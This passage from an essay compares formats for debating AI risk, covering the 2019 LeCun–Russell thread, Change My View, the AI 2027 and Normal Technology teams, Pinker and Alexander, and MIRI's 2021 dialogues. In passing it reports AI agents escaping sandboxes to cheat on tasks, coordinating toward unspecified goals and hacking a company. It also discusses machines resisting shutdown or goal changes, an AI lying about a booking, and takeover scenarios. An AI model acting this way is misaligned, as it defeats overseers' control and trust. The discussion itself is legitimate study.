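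The discussion of the proposal for a second machine made slightly more progress. Russell called Zador's armed protector robots "frankly terrifying," and LeCun explained that he meant a police force with authority only over AI systems. When LeCun suggested that equally powerful AI could set the objectives of other AI, Bengio replied that systems trained to judge other systems tend to be biased, so the idea needed much more research. Nobody replied to LeCun's first point, though Olds had already answered it. The goal of making as much money as possible is never finished, so an AI with that goal would always have a reason to resist being switched off.

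### How the thread does on the five tests

Bengio did most of the restating of views, and halfway through he summarized both sides' arguments in order. Zador agreed with much of the summary, LeCun corrected its description of the defensive machines, and Russell didn't comment. LeCun and Russell were much worse at restating each other's views on their own. Each accused the other of "completely missing the point," and LeCun brought up an old magazine interview in which, by his reading, Russell had called him stupid.

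The disagreement became more precise. LeCun ended by suggesting that he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives, must do so whenever bad effects appear, and should be able to do so easily by interacting with it. He thought they might still disagree about the risk of accidentally building very powerful systems with "badly-designed and (somehow) un-modifiable objectives." This is far narrower than the article's claim about intelligence and dominance, and it is close to a crux.

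But the word "somehow" leaves out the argument that started the thread. If a robot has reason to avoid being switched off because it would then fail to fetch the coffee, it has much the same reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to fetching tea. Instrumental convergence thus explains how an objective could become hard to modify. Nobody in the transcript pointed this out, although doing so would have given LeCun and Russell the next point to argue about.

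Bengio suggested that the two sides might also disagree because LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people can solve the problem of misaligned values, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If so, they differed over how much risk to tolerate as well as how much there was. Neither side gave a number, so nobody could check whether Bengio was right.

The participants made only small concessions. LeCun agreed that designing good objectives is hard, and Zador agreed that aligning AI with human values is important and unsolved. Bengio granted that people have much more control over machines' objectives than over other people's. None of them said he had changed his mind, and they set no test or date for settling the disagreement.

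The transcript has been the most useful result. More than 30 later posts and comments link to it. One reader said it had helped them understand experts who aren't worried. To this reader, those experts seemed to expect alignment to be easy, and controlling AI to be easy enough to cover any gaps. The reader also called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate" and said they would never have found this one without the transcript.

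### What LeCun, Russell and Bengio have said since

Bengio, who in 2019 didn't expect such machines soon, has moved furthest. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* reports that by October 2023 he was arguing with LeCun on Facebook again. That exchange began when LeCun asked experts who didn't believe in extinction threats to speak up, which invited allies more than critics.

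Bengio now wants to remove goals from the core of an AI system. As Fortune (2026) described his proposal, the core model would only make honest predictions, and developers could build more capable systems on top of it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio and 15 co-authors give a formal argument that such a model can predict what agents will do without being an agent itself.

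LeCun rejected Bengio's proposal in a February 2026 post, reproduced on the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). He wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and again recommended his own design with built-in goals and safety constraints. He also repeated his 2023 view that language models are intrinsically unsafe, noted that Bengio agreed, and said the danger comes from their having no objectives and merely imitating the people who wrote their training text. In a separate interview, Rob Wiblin suggested that the proposal was more compatible with agency than people had realized, and Bengio agreed and said he could have communicated it better.

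LeCun's point about imitation weakens the argument from evolution that he and Zador made in 2019, because a system that never evolved can still learn a survival instinct from text written by people who did. Russell now makes this argument too. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) reports his warning that such an instinct would give AI systems a reason to act first against people if they faced a general threat. In 2019 he had argued that no instinct was necessary. Bengio combines the two arguments in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026, where he describes survival as a stepping stone toward almost any goal and adds that training on human writing may reinforce the drive to survive.

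LeCun's objection that no AI system was autonomous is also out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Bengio wrote that in the year's incidents, agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had coordinated toward goals that nobody specified. LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, for being "leaky and horribly designed," and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do.

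That defense would also cover the coffee robot, which does what people asked by a method nobody wanted. The incidents do count against LeCun's 2019 assumption that competent designers would include adequate safeguards, since by his own account a leading company failed to. They don't show that such failures could threaten humanity's existence, and he still thinks the failures are "totally preventable." *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that at an event in Seoul that October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with calling them intrinsically unsafe in February.

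So all three have developed their views, but largely in articles, talks and interviews. No thread between the camps in 2025 or 2026 appears to have ended in a stated concession or an agreed test. LeCun's February post, a response to a talk, at least identified a point of agreement.

### Why threads are still worth having

The 2019 thread began with a question from Olds, who was not one of the well-known researchers in it. LeCun had just published an article about why machines wouldn't want to dominate anyone, and a stranger could tell him immediately that the article missed his opponents' main argument. Olds might have had to wait for audience questions at a live debate, and LeCun could have ignored him in a magazine.

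Threads also let experts answer one another directly, without an editor or organizer. Russell got replies from both of the article's authors, and Bengio became the moderator by asking LeCun a question and then summarizing the answers. A thread can also start a longer exchange, as social media posts did with later letters involving Steven Pinker. But the 2019 thread depended heavily on Bengio, and Facebook doesn't ensure that anyone will moderate as he did.

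### A forum with rules for changing one's mind

On Change My View, a Reddit community, anyone who starts a discussion must state an opinion they accept may be wrong, give their reasons in at least 500 characters, and reply to challengers promptly. If a reply changes their view, they award it a delta (Δ) and explain how and why. Moderators enforce these rules, and a program publicly ranks users by the deltas they have earned.

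An ordinary feed requires none of this. LeCun was sharing an article he had written, not asking people to find its flaws, and Facebook had no feature for crediting Olds or Russell if they changed his view, even partially. On Change My View, the poster says from the start that they might concede, and the challenger gains status when the poster does. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) put the forum's membership at over 3 million as of March 2023.

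*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) collected more than 20,000 Change My View discussions from 2013 to 2015. Even there, most posters didn't change their view, and those who did tended to do so early in an exchange. Some back-and-forth between a challenger and the poster was associated with a better chance of persuasion, but none of the 129 challengers who replied six or more times in such an exchange succeeded. In the 2019 transcript, LeCun wrote nine comments and Russell seven, well past the point at which people on Change My View give way. The length of an exchange may not cause the failure, since people who are easily persuaded have less reason to keep arguing.

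Changes of mind were also more common when more challengers took part, up to a point. This seems to be due more to the variety of arguments than to the pressure of being outnumbered. When Tan and colleagues compared branches of a discussion with the same number of replies, those with a single challenger led to a change of mind more often than those with several. These findings give some support to letting anyone join a debate and leaving each line of argument to one person.

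The best single predictor of a challenger's success was using different words from the poster's own, which may mean the challenger had brought in something new. Challengers who linked to evidence succeeded more often, and those who used very intense language succeeded less often. Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these features changed people's minds. Human judges did no better than chance at guessing from the original post whether its writer was open to persuasion, and a computer model did only slightly better.

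Ranking may have affected some of these results. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth, and this early advantage also held for newcomers to the forum. Users' votes affect the order in which Reddit shows replies, so early challengers may have gained partly from being easier to see. The study didn't measure hostility, so it can't show whether votes and rankings make people ruder.

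A delta is also a weak measure of updating. The poster decides what counts as a change and doesn't have to say how large it was, and nobody has to make a prediction. A skeptic could award one after raising their estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to either 0.2% or 20%.

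## Exchanges of essays and jointly written statements

An essay can record what a delta leaves out, such as how much someone changed their mind, and it gives the other side a complete argument to answer. Opponents can take turns rebutting each other's essays, or they can write one text together and revise it until they are all willing to sign. People arguing about AI have done both. In one dispute, largely the same people debated live and then wrote a joint statement within about six months.

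### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a sudden takeover

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought an AI good enough at designing AI could improve itself, use its new abilities to find more improvements, and become overwhelmingly powerful before anyone else caught up. People in the field came to call this scenario "foom". Hanson expected many competing firms and machines to share the gains, buying and copying one another's advances as firms do now.

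Their essays showed that the dispute was less about speed than it first seemed. Hanson pointed out that the economy had started growing many times faster after the arrival of farming, and again after industry. He thought the world economy might double every week or two if another such shift came, and he expected emulations of human brains to cause it. But he denied that one small group would end up with most of the new wealth and power. Yudkowsky replied that history was a poor guide because the design of the human brain had stayed much the same through the earlier shifts, whereas this time the intelligence making the improvements would itself be improving.

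They debated again in 2011, this time in person at the trading firm Jane Street. The audience voted before and after, and Hanson gained more votes. He wrote afterward that the result probably reflected little on him, since contrarians usually win such contests. More usefully, he reduced the dispute to something close to a double crux, the question of how big the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. One team could leap ahead by finding a few huge insights, but it is unlikely to find enough alone if progress depends on thousands of small ones.

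Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson has changed sides. In 2017 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go without studying human games, and within days it was better than the version that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his view, and has since said that events went further in his direction than he had expected. Hanson replied that skill at one game revealed little about thinking in general, and in 2023 he was still unconvinced. They had found the right question but hadn't agreed beforehand on what kind of advance would count as a big insight. Language models haven't settled the question. One general method has produced a wide range of abilities, as Yudkowsky might have hoped. But the models depend on an enormous stock of human writing, and several companies have built comparable ones, which is closer to the world Hanson described.

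### Two accounts of the coming decade

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems automate AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that he and his co-authors had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The pace of events was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they started writing.

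The same month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. They argue that AI does good or harm only once people deploy it, and that this takes time because companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to adapt. A more capable model doesn't remove these obstacles. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

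Narayanan and Kapoor object to being called AI skeptics, and their objection is fair on economic effects. On safety, they are much closer to the skeptical camp. They argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that controlling it doesn't look particularly hard.

### The live debates

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, brought Lifland and Kapoor together for an online event on May 6, 2025, which MacKenzie announced in *Live Debate*. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish reports that they agreed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would not come overnight, though they expected it at very different times. Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated a month later on Bankless' podcast *LIMITLESS* (2025). Kokotajlo and Kapoor have also appeared together on the podcast Hard Fork.

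In *On different worldviews*, a blogger who leans toward Narayanan and Kapoor's view complained that a debate between people from the two camps had left too little time to discuss their cruxes properly. The blogger didn't name the debate, but the complaint would fit the one between Kokotajlo and Narayanan, which ran for about 71 minutes. According to its chapter list, the Limitless episode spent over 25 minutes on whether AI is a normal technology, but less than eight on whether its dangers are manageable or existential, and about eight on what reaching AGI would mean.

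One of the clearest concessions in the dispute came in conversation. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor considered its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but thought its predictions about AI's effects on society mostly pointed the wrong way. They report that Kokotajlo conceded the second point in a podcast discussion with one of them. The concession mattered because their theory is that AI's effects on society are much harder to predict than its abilities.

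### Why the rebuttals missed their target

Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why they doubted that anyone could find a sensible middle ground. They see the two texts as coherent worldviews with different ideas about what causes what, so someone who takes half of each may end up with contradictory views. They admit this also means that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything.

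The two teams even disagree about which questions are worth asking. The AI 2027 team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. The AI 2027 team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and sees their lack of a detailed scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only to people who already accept the AI 2027 worldview. They would rather measure what AI is doing now, since the two teams disagree even about how fast people are adopting it.

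The blogger and *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander published a long rebuttal of *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor thought he wrote it in good faith but mostly talked past them. One crux for Alexander was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, and he was surprised that they had barely mentioned it. They had said little about it because they don't think it would lead to superintelligence. In their view, the main obstacles are outside the AI system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

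Another example was Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Alexander answered that evolution on the African savanna had never selected for forecasting skill, so there was no reason to think humans were near the limit. They had already argued that human ability isn't fixed by biology, because people keep acquiring better tools, including AI. They read his response several times and still couldn't tell where they agreed with it.

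They declined to answer point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn. They preferred moderated conversations, and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. In a conversation, people can correct a misunderstanding immediately, and if the conversation stays private until someone edits it, they can also ask stupid questions.

### What the two teams signed

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk on November 12. It grew out of a July workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, where Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They disagreed "wildly" about the long run, but their predictions for the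 next few years overlapped substantially. Carlini wrote a first draft from his conversations with both teams, and the others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

The signatories define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt to new situations, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. The table lists their main points of agreement and remaining differences.

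| What they signed together | What the AI 2027 authors think | What Narayanan and Kapoor think |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists | It may stop being normal somewhat earlier | The normal-technology view may still help if strong AGI comes gradually |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | It will more likely than not arrive within a decade | Building it requires feedback from the real world, which limits the pace |
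| AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Some benchmarks are important evidence about automating AI research | High scores don't mean AI can do the job, and people will outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks in 2029 | Developers will probably fix this within ten years | It will probably take much longer |
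| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | A far more important technology will follow very quickly | AI will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did |
| Alignment is unsolved, and people need other safeguards too | Other safeguards will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman | Other safeguards will help people manage AI's effects |
| Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | Automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion | A shortage of real-world data and other limits could prevent one |

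They also agreed that current AI systems must not have independent control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making. They wanted companies to disclose their safety measures, outside auditors to test advanced models regularly, and governments to protect whistleblowers and hire people who understand the technology. Both teams thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, partly because defenders could use AI against threats such as cyberattacks.

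### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor came closest to naming observations that would count against their view. They agreed that it will have failed or stopped being useful if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They also acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In an earlier conversation published by Asterisk, Narayanan had said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, which is easier to check.

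Their forecasting prediction is also testable in principle, although they made it hard to disprove. They compare AI with trained people, particularly teams, using simple automated tools, and they expect advances in AI to help the people too. Unless someone specifies which tools are allowed, they could respond to a win for AI by giving the people better ones.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave numbers instead. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, respectively. When they published *AI 2027* seven months earlier, those dates had been 2028, 2031 and 2031. This is a measurable update of two to four years, but they put it down to recent events and improvements to their forecasting model and don't attribute it to arguments from Narayanan and Kapoor. They named no single observation that would persuade them to treat strong AGI as a normal technology.

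A reader of Asterisk asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The joint text listed none, but its signatories wrote that they were still working together on measures to show which future was coming. Narayanan and Kapoor also planned to turn their system for testing AI agents into an early warning system that would detect when agents had become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work. Passing such a threshold would be a harder test of their theory that obstacles outside the technology would slow its effects.

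### How the joint predictions have held up

The prediction about benchmarks has held up well so far. By the end of 2026, AI had largely solved many of the tests that were hard in 2025. But the signatories said only that full success by 2027 or 2028 was "possible", so they would not have been wrong if AI had fallen short.

The signatories were similarly cautious about everyday tasks, such as asking AI to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient time but wouldn't book London by mistake. The signatories thought AI might still sometimes fail that badly at the end of 2029, and then lie about having made the booking. Since they said only that such failures wouldn't make them very surprised, reliable booking in 2029 would hardly refute them.

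The signatories also made a bolder prediction that already looks doubtful. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to "independently discover new science." People still do most jobs, but in October 2026 Alexander noted that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The following month the programmer Vitalik Buterin, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), cited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, as a sign of how far AI had come from the chatbots of 2024. A defender could argue that these systems weren't working independently, or that mathematics isn't science. The signatories didn't define either term, but most readers in 2025 would surely have thought the prediction ruled out results like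 these.

They also wrote that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and would be unable to work autonomously for long periods. By late 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face on their own. Unless strong AGI has already arrived, which few people would say, this description was also too cautious.

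Both teams thus erred in the same direction. They had been talking to one another for months and drew on the same public evidence about AI, so their agreement was weaker evidence than their different worldviews might have suggested.

The surprise may also have pushed them further apart. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more doubtful of their views, because their argument never depended on AI's abilities improving slowly. A proof is an especially weak test of that argument, since nobody has to try it out in a hospital or persuade a company to adopt it. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026, so its members may no longer accept the joint prediction that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.

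### What the joint text had that the debates lacked

The joint text has several advantages over the debates. It uses an agreed definition of strong AGI, so readers know what the dates refer to. It gives the AI 2027 authors' individual forecasts, which show that all three by then expected slower progress than the 2027 story describes. It also presents the two teams' views side by side, each in words that the team itself approved. This comes close to meeting the first test of progress, that people can restate an opponent's view to the opponent's satisfaction. However, the signatories did not have to write the descriptions of each other's views, so each team may have supplied its own.

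The drafting process probably helped. Someone who thinks an opponent has misdescribed their position can refuse to sign until the description is right. In a live debate, they have to spend their next turn correcting it instead of discussing AI. Footnotes helped too. The AI 2027 team used one to explain that AI might stop being a normal technology before strong AGI arrived, a qualification that would have been awkward to make on stage.

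But the joint text came last, after the participants had debated live, read each other's essays and taken part in workshops and private conversations. They may have understood one another better by November than in May. The formats also involved slightly different people. Lifland debated Kapoor and Kokotajlo debated Narayanan, while all four worked on the statement with Larsen and Carlini. Alexander, whose rebuttal had gone badly wrong, didn't sign it.

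Carlini's role is another possible explanation. He listened to both teams and wrote the first draft, so neither had to start by attacking or accepting the other's text. A debate with an equally well-prepared moderator and several hours might have produced many of the same clarifications. The participants also wanted to cooperate. Alexander's rebuttal had credited Narayanan and Kapoor with "putting their money where their mouth is" on working with opponents. Less willing opponents might have abandoned the draft after the first round of edits.

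### Whether they chose the easy points

As a statement of shared views, *Common Ground* predictably leaves out some of the hardest disagreements. It contains no probability of human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for strong AGI. Almost anyone could accept several of its points, such as that governments should understand AI. Others are true largely because of how the statement defines its terms. For example, it defines strong AGI as able to do virtually everything that top humans can do, and faster, so it would obviously be strange to have it within ten years.

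The workshop is the best evidence against this objection. Its participants were trying to find disagreements, so their agreement about the next few years was unexpected. Some of the points were also concessions. The AI 2027 team, famous for a story in which the decisive events happen in 2027, signed a statement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though they added that they agreed "only barely". Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their whole approach would fail in a world their opponents considered more likely than not.

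The statement also listed many of the remaining disagreements next to the points of agreement. Readers who see that alignment is unsolved also see right away that one team considers solving it extremely important for strong AGI, while the other would rely more on different safeguards. The statement would have been much less useful without these disagreements.

The statement's main weakness is that agreement about the near future makes the dispute harder to settle. If both teams expect roughly the same events until 2029, those events can happen without favoring either team. Events that neither team expected would be more useful, but the statement gives little guidance on how each should respond to them. A second joint text on how to interpret such surprises would have been harder to write and probably more valuable. The first one seems to have left much unresolved, since a year after it appeared,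 Buterin's essay still divided opinion into roughly two schools, one expecting something as big as the industrial revolution or the internet and the other fearing superintelligence within three years.

### Pinker and Alexander take turns

The psychologist Steven Pinker and Alexander had already disagreed about AI in 2022, in an email discussion about whether language models would keep getting smarter as developers made them larger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also took part, recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

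On September 20, 2026, Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate "anywhere, anytime", with money at stake. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called debates with an audience vote a spectator sport that reduces a complicated question to two sides, rewards clever put-downs, brings out people's desire to dominate, and depends on who happens to be in the audience. He had taken part in only one and won it, but observers hadn't found it edifying. He liked the idea of betting, but thought people should bet on verifiable predictions instead of on who could persuade an audience.

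Pinker also apologized for any unintended offense, and said he admired Alexander and agreed with him about almost everything. He didn't withdraw his claim that most stories of AI catastrophe are "preposterous".

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) conceded to Pinker on October 6 that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, but said that finding the truth had never been his purpose. He had wanted the confrontation because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonorable, and he wanted to read it back to him on stage and watch him squirm.

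Their argument about AI was more substantial. Pinker argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising until a machine knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied that he needed to claim only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He added that mental abilities tend to go together in people, rats and primates, and that AI models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and predict politics better.

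Alexander then went through Pinker's record. By his account, Pinker had guessed in 2022 that larger models would not overcome GPT-3's failures on questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. GPT-4 could answer that easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't infer that a person alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. These examples count strongly against Pinker's expectations about how fast AI would improve. They don't settle his claim about observation and experiment, which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will need feedback from the real world.

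Pinker's written remarks in 2022 and 2023 were specific enough for Alexander to compare them with what happened, though they were not formal forecasts. This advantage of written exchanges took years to appear. If the two had agreed on the wording of a forecast and a date for checking it, Pinker would have had to say in advance what he would conclude if he was wrong.

Pinker (2026) replied on November 23 with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay that takes almost an hour to read. In a satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) treats the quarrel as narrower than its length suggests. Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it, though Alexander would accept a permanent ban on machines smarter than people if alignment research can't keep up. Pinker dismisses Alexander's estimates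 of the chance of extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three, as "moods with decimal points".

Robbins also identified a possible crux. Pinker finds it reassuring that AI depends on chips and electricity that people produce, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of both. They could seek evidence on this by asking, for instance, how many power stations or chip factories will let AI make major decisions without human approval by 2030. Robbins' scorecard includes no such question and no bet on one, although Pinker had recommended verifiable bets two months earlier. A few days after his essay, Pinker made his case again on a podcast, where he was the only guest listed (Shermer, 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*).

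The exchange began with a personal quarrel and had nobody like Carlini to prepare a shared draft, so its problems can't all be blamed on taking turns. But Pinker's November essay contains a mistake that a joint draft would probably have caught. He observed that Alexander hadn't dated his extinction forecast, then brought up 2027, "about six weeks from now", as the year *AI 2027* had considered most likely, though he acknowledged that its median dates were later. Those dates were for the arrival of extremely capable AI. In the passage Pinker quoted at the start of his essay, the AI doesn't kill anyone until mid-2030.

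## Long recorded and moderated dialogues

In a conversation, someone would probably have caught Pinker's mistake too. In autumn 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tested how much long conversations help with deeper disagreements. It set up chatrooms where researchers from several groups argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky about advanced AI, then published the logs.

### How the 2021 conversations worked

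The participants typed their messages on Discord, a chat service, in blocks of about 90 minutes with breaks. Other researchers watched and could comment. Nate Soares moderated the first conversations, between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, and he and Ngo kept running summaries in a shared document. MIRI calls the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw", though its editors fixed typos, moved some messages and removed a few names. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, and several others joined later conversations.

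All the participants came from the camp that is worried about AI. They already agreed that machines could become far more capable than people and that this could end very badly. They also shared a vocabulary and mostly trusted one another. If they had trouble understanding each other, people from opposite camps would probably have more. Opposite camps may find it easier to identify something to bet on, though, because people with similar outlooks often expect similar things in the near future.

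### Ngo and Yudkowsky on how hard alignment is

Ngo and Yudkowsky began on September 5. Ngo agreed that people would struggle to align arbitrarily capable AI, but he was more hopeful because at some point AI systems would be doing most of the work. Yudkowsky replied that a few groups would get dangerous AI first, and that one of them would have three months to two years to stop everyone else from destroying the world with it. He calls an action that achieves this a pivotal act. His usual example, which he doesn't propose doing, is to build tiny self-replicating machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to run AI.

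Ngo suggested another pivotal act, using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would require an AI so dangerous and so well aligned that anyone who had one should do something easier with it first. "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end," Ngo wrote, 16 minutes into the conversation.

Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of the next hour on mathematics. Ngo thought an AI trained only to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky answered that people underestimate how much different abilities have in common. He thought that just as a system that drives red cars very well is close to being able to drive blue ones, an AI good enough at science would be close to being able to take over the world. He allowed that theorem proving might be an exception, and said that if a machine-checked proof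 could save the world, building the prover would become the obvious line of research.

Yudkowsky and Ngo could have agreed completely about theorem provers and still disagreed about humanity's chances, because they also disagreed about how a limited AI could help. Yudkowsky cared little about what such an AI could do safely unless it could also perform a pivotal act. He joked that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. Ngo expected early systems to create wealth, advance science and make people take the danger more seriously, though he admitted that his ideas about pivotal acts weren't very specific.

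During the first break, Soares suggested that one crux was whether an AI capable of a pivotal act would, by default, use its outputs to steer the future. Ngo accepted this for the plan of handing alignment research to AI, and perhaps for some other plans, but not for all.

Ngo and Yudkowsky had mixed results when they tried to restate each other's views. Ngo wrote out Yudkowsky's position, then changed the wording after Yudkowsky objected that he was talking about what would happen first with methods like today's. When Ngo asked for a summary in return, Yudkowsky doubted that he could give one "in a non-straw way". He did better with a smaller claim. Ngo had suggested that an AI might have only a "shallow" understanding of how to affect the world. Yudkowsky took this to mean that the AI had memorized many patterns and would fail on examples slightly different from them, and Ngo said that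 was roughly right.

The conversation produced few claims that later events could test. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's theory ruled out AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it ruled out very little. AI has since made that progress, but his theory allowed for it, so the result hardly counts against him. It doesn't clearly support Ngo either. He had imagined an AI mathematician with little ability to act in the world, whereas companies now use the same general kind of model to prove theorems and to run agents that work alone for hours.

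### What Ngo and Yudkowsky said about the format

In a comment added that November, Yudkowsky wrote that he had come with points to make and Ngo had come with questions, so he sometimes seemed to be dodging Ngo's questions. He thought it would have looked better if both had stated their positions first, or if he had simply answered what Ngo asked. Ngo noticed the same imbalance. After spending much of the debate "poking Eliezer about his views", he wrote up his own at the end of September. He expected narrow AI to become superhuman at many kinds of scientific research and was optimistic about training AI on limited tasks with human feedback.

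They had also failed to settle how useful Yudkowsky's central concept, "consequentialism", was. He uses the word for a process that searches through possible futures and picks actions that lead to the ones it scores highly. He believed any AI able to perform a pivotal act would work this way. According to MIRI's account of the second conversation, Ngo doubted that the concept helped much in predicting what such an AI would be like.

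Yudkowsky did say that a separate effort with the researcher Ajeya Cotra had shown him how much ground he needed to cover to explain himself, and had made him more reluctant to try again in a chatroom.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents their argument as a successor to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. In MIRI's summary, Christiano thought systems like GPT-3 were already the basic technology, and companies would scale it up over decades with gradual and fairly predictable effects. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and once somebody did, it would quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

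These theories are hard to bet on because they differ most about events late in AI's development. Yudkowsky listed some events he thought more likely in Christiano's world than in his own, including ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion being spent on training one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect programmers to earn that much, and thought the $10 trillion model would come only after people had already faced the danger from misaligned AI. He was willing to bet on fast growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly collect until just before the end of the world. They also couldn't find a near-term event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't.

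In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which top high school students try to solve six very hard problems over two days. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano first gave less than 4%. He raised this to 8% after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs, as he explained in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He kept 4% for a harder feat, solving the single hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

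Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published the figures and invited Yudkowsky to revise his. Christiano also emailed him, then treated Yudkowsky's 16% as exact. The terms were still slightly unclear, because Yudkowsky had talked about the end of 2025, while Christiano had talked about an AI built before that summer's contest. Yudkowsky had also refused to be bound by an existing challenge's rule that the AI must be open source.

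Christiano then wrote down how he would respond if he lost, which hardly anyone in the stage debates, threads or essays had done. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. To be consistent, he should then have lowered the second figure to about 28% if there was no gold medal, since he thought that outcome much more likely. A silver or bronze medal would change nothing.

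### How far one gold medal should move an observer

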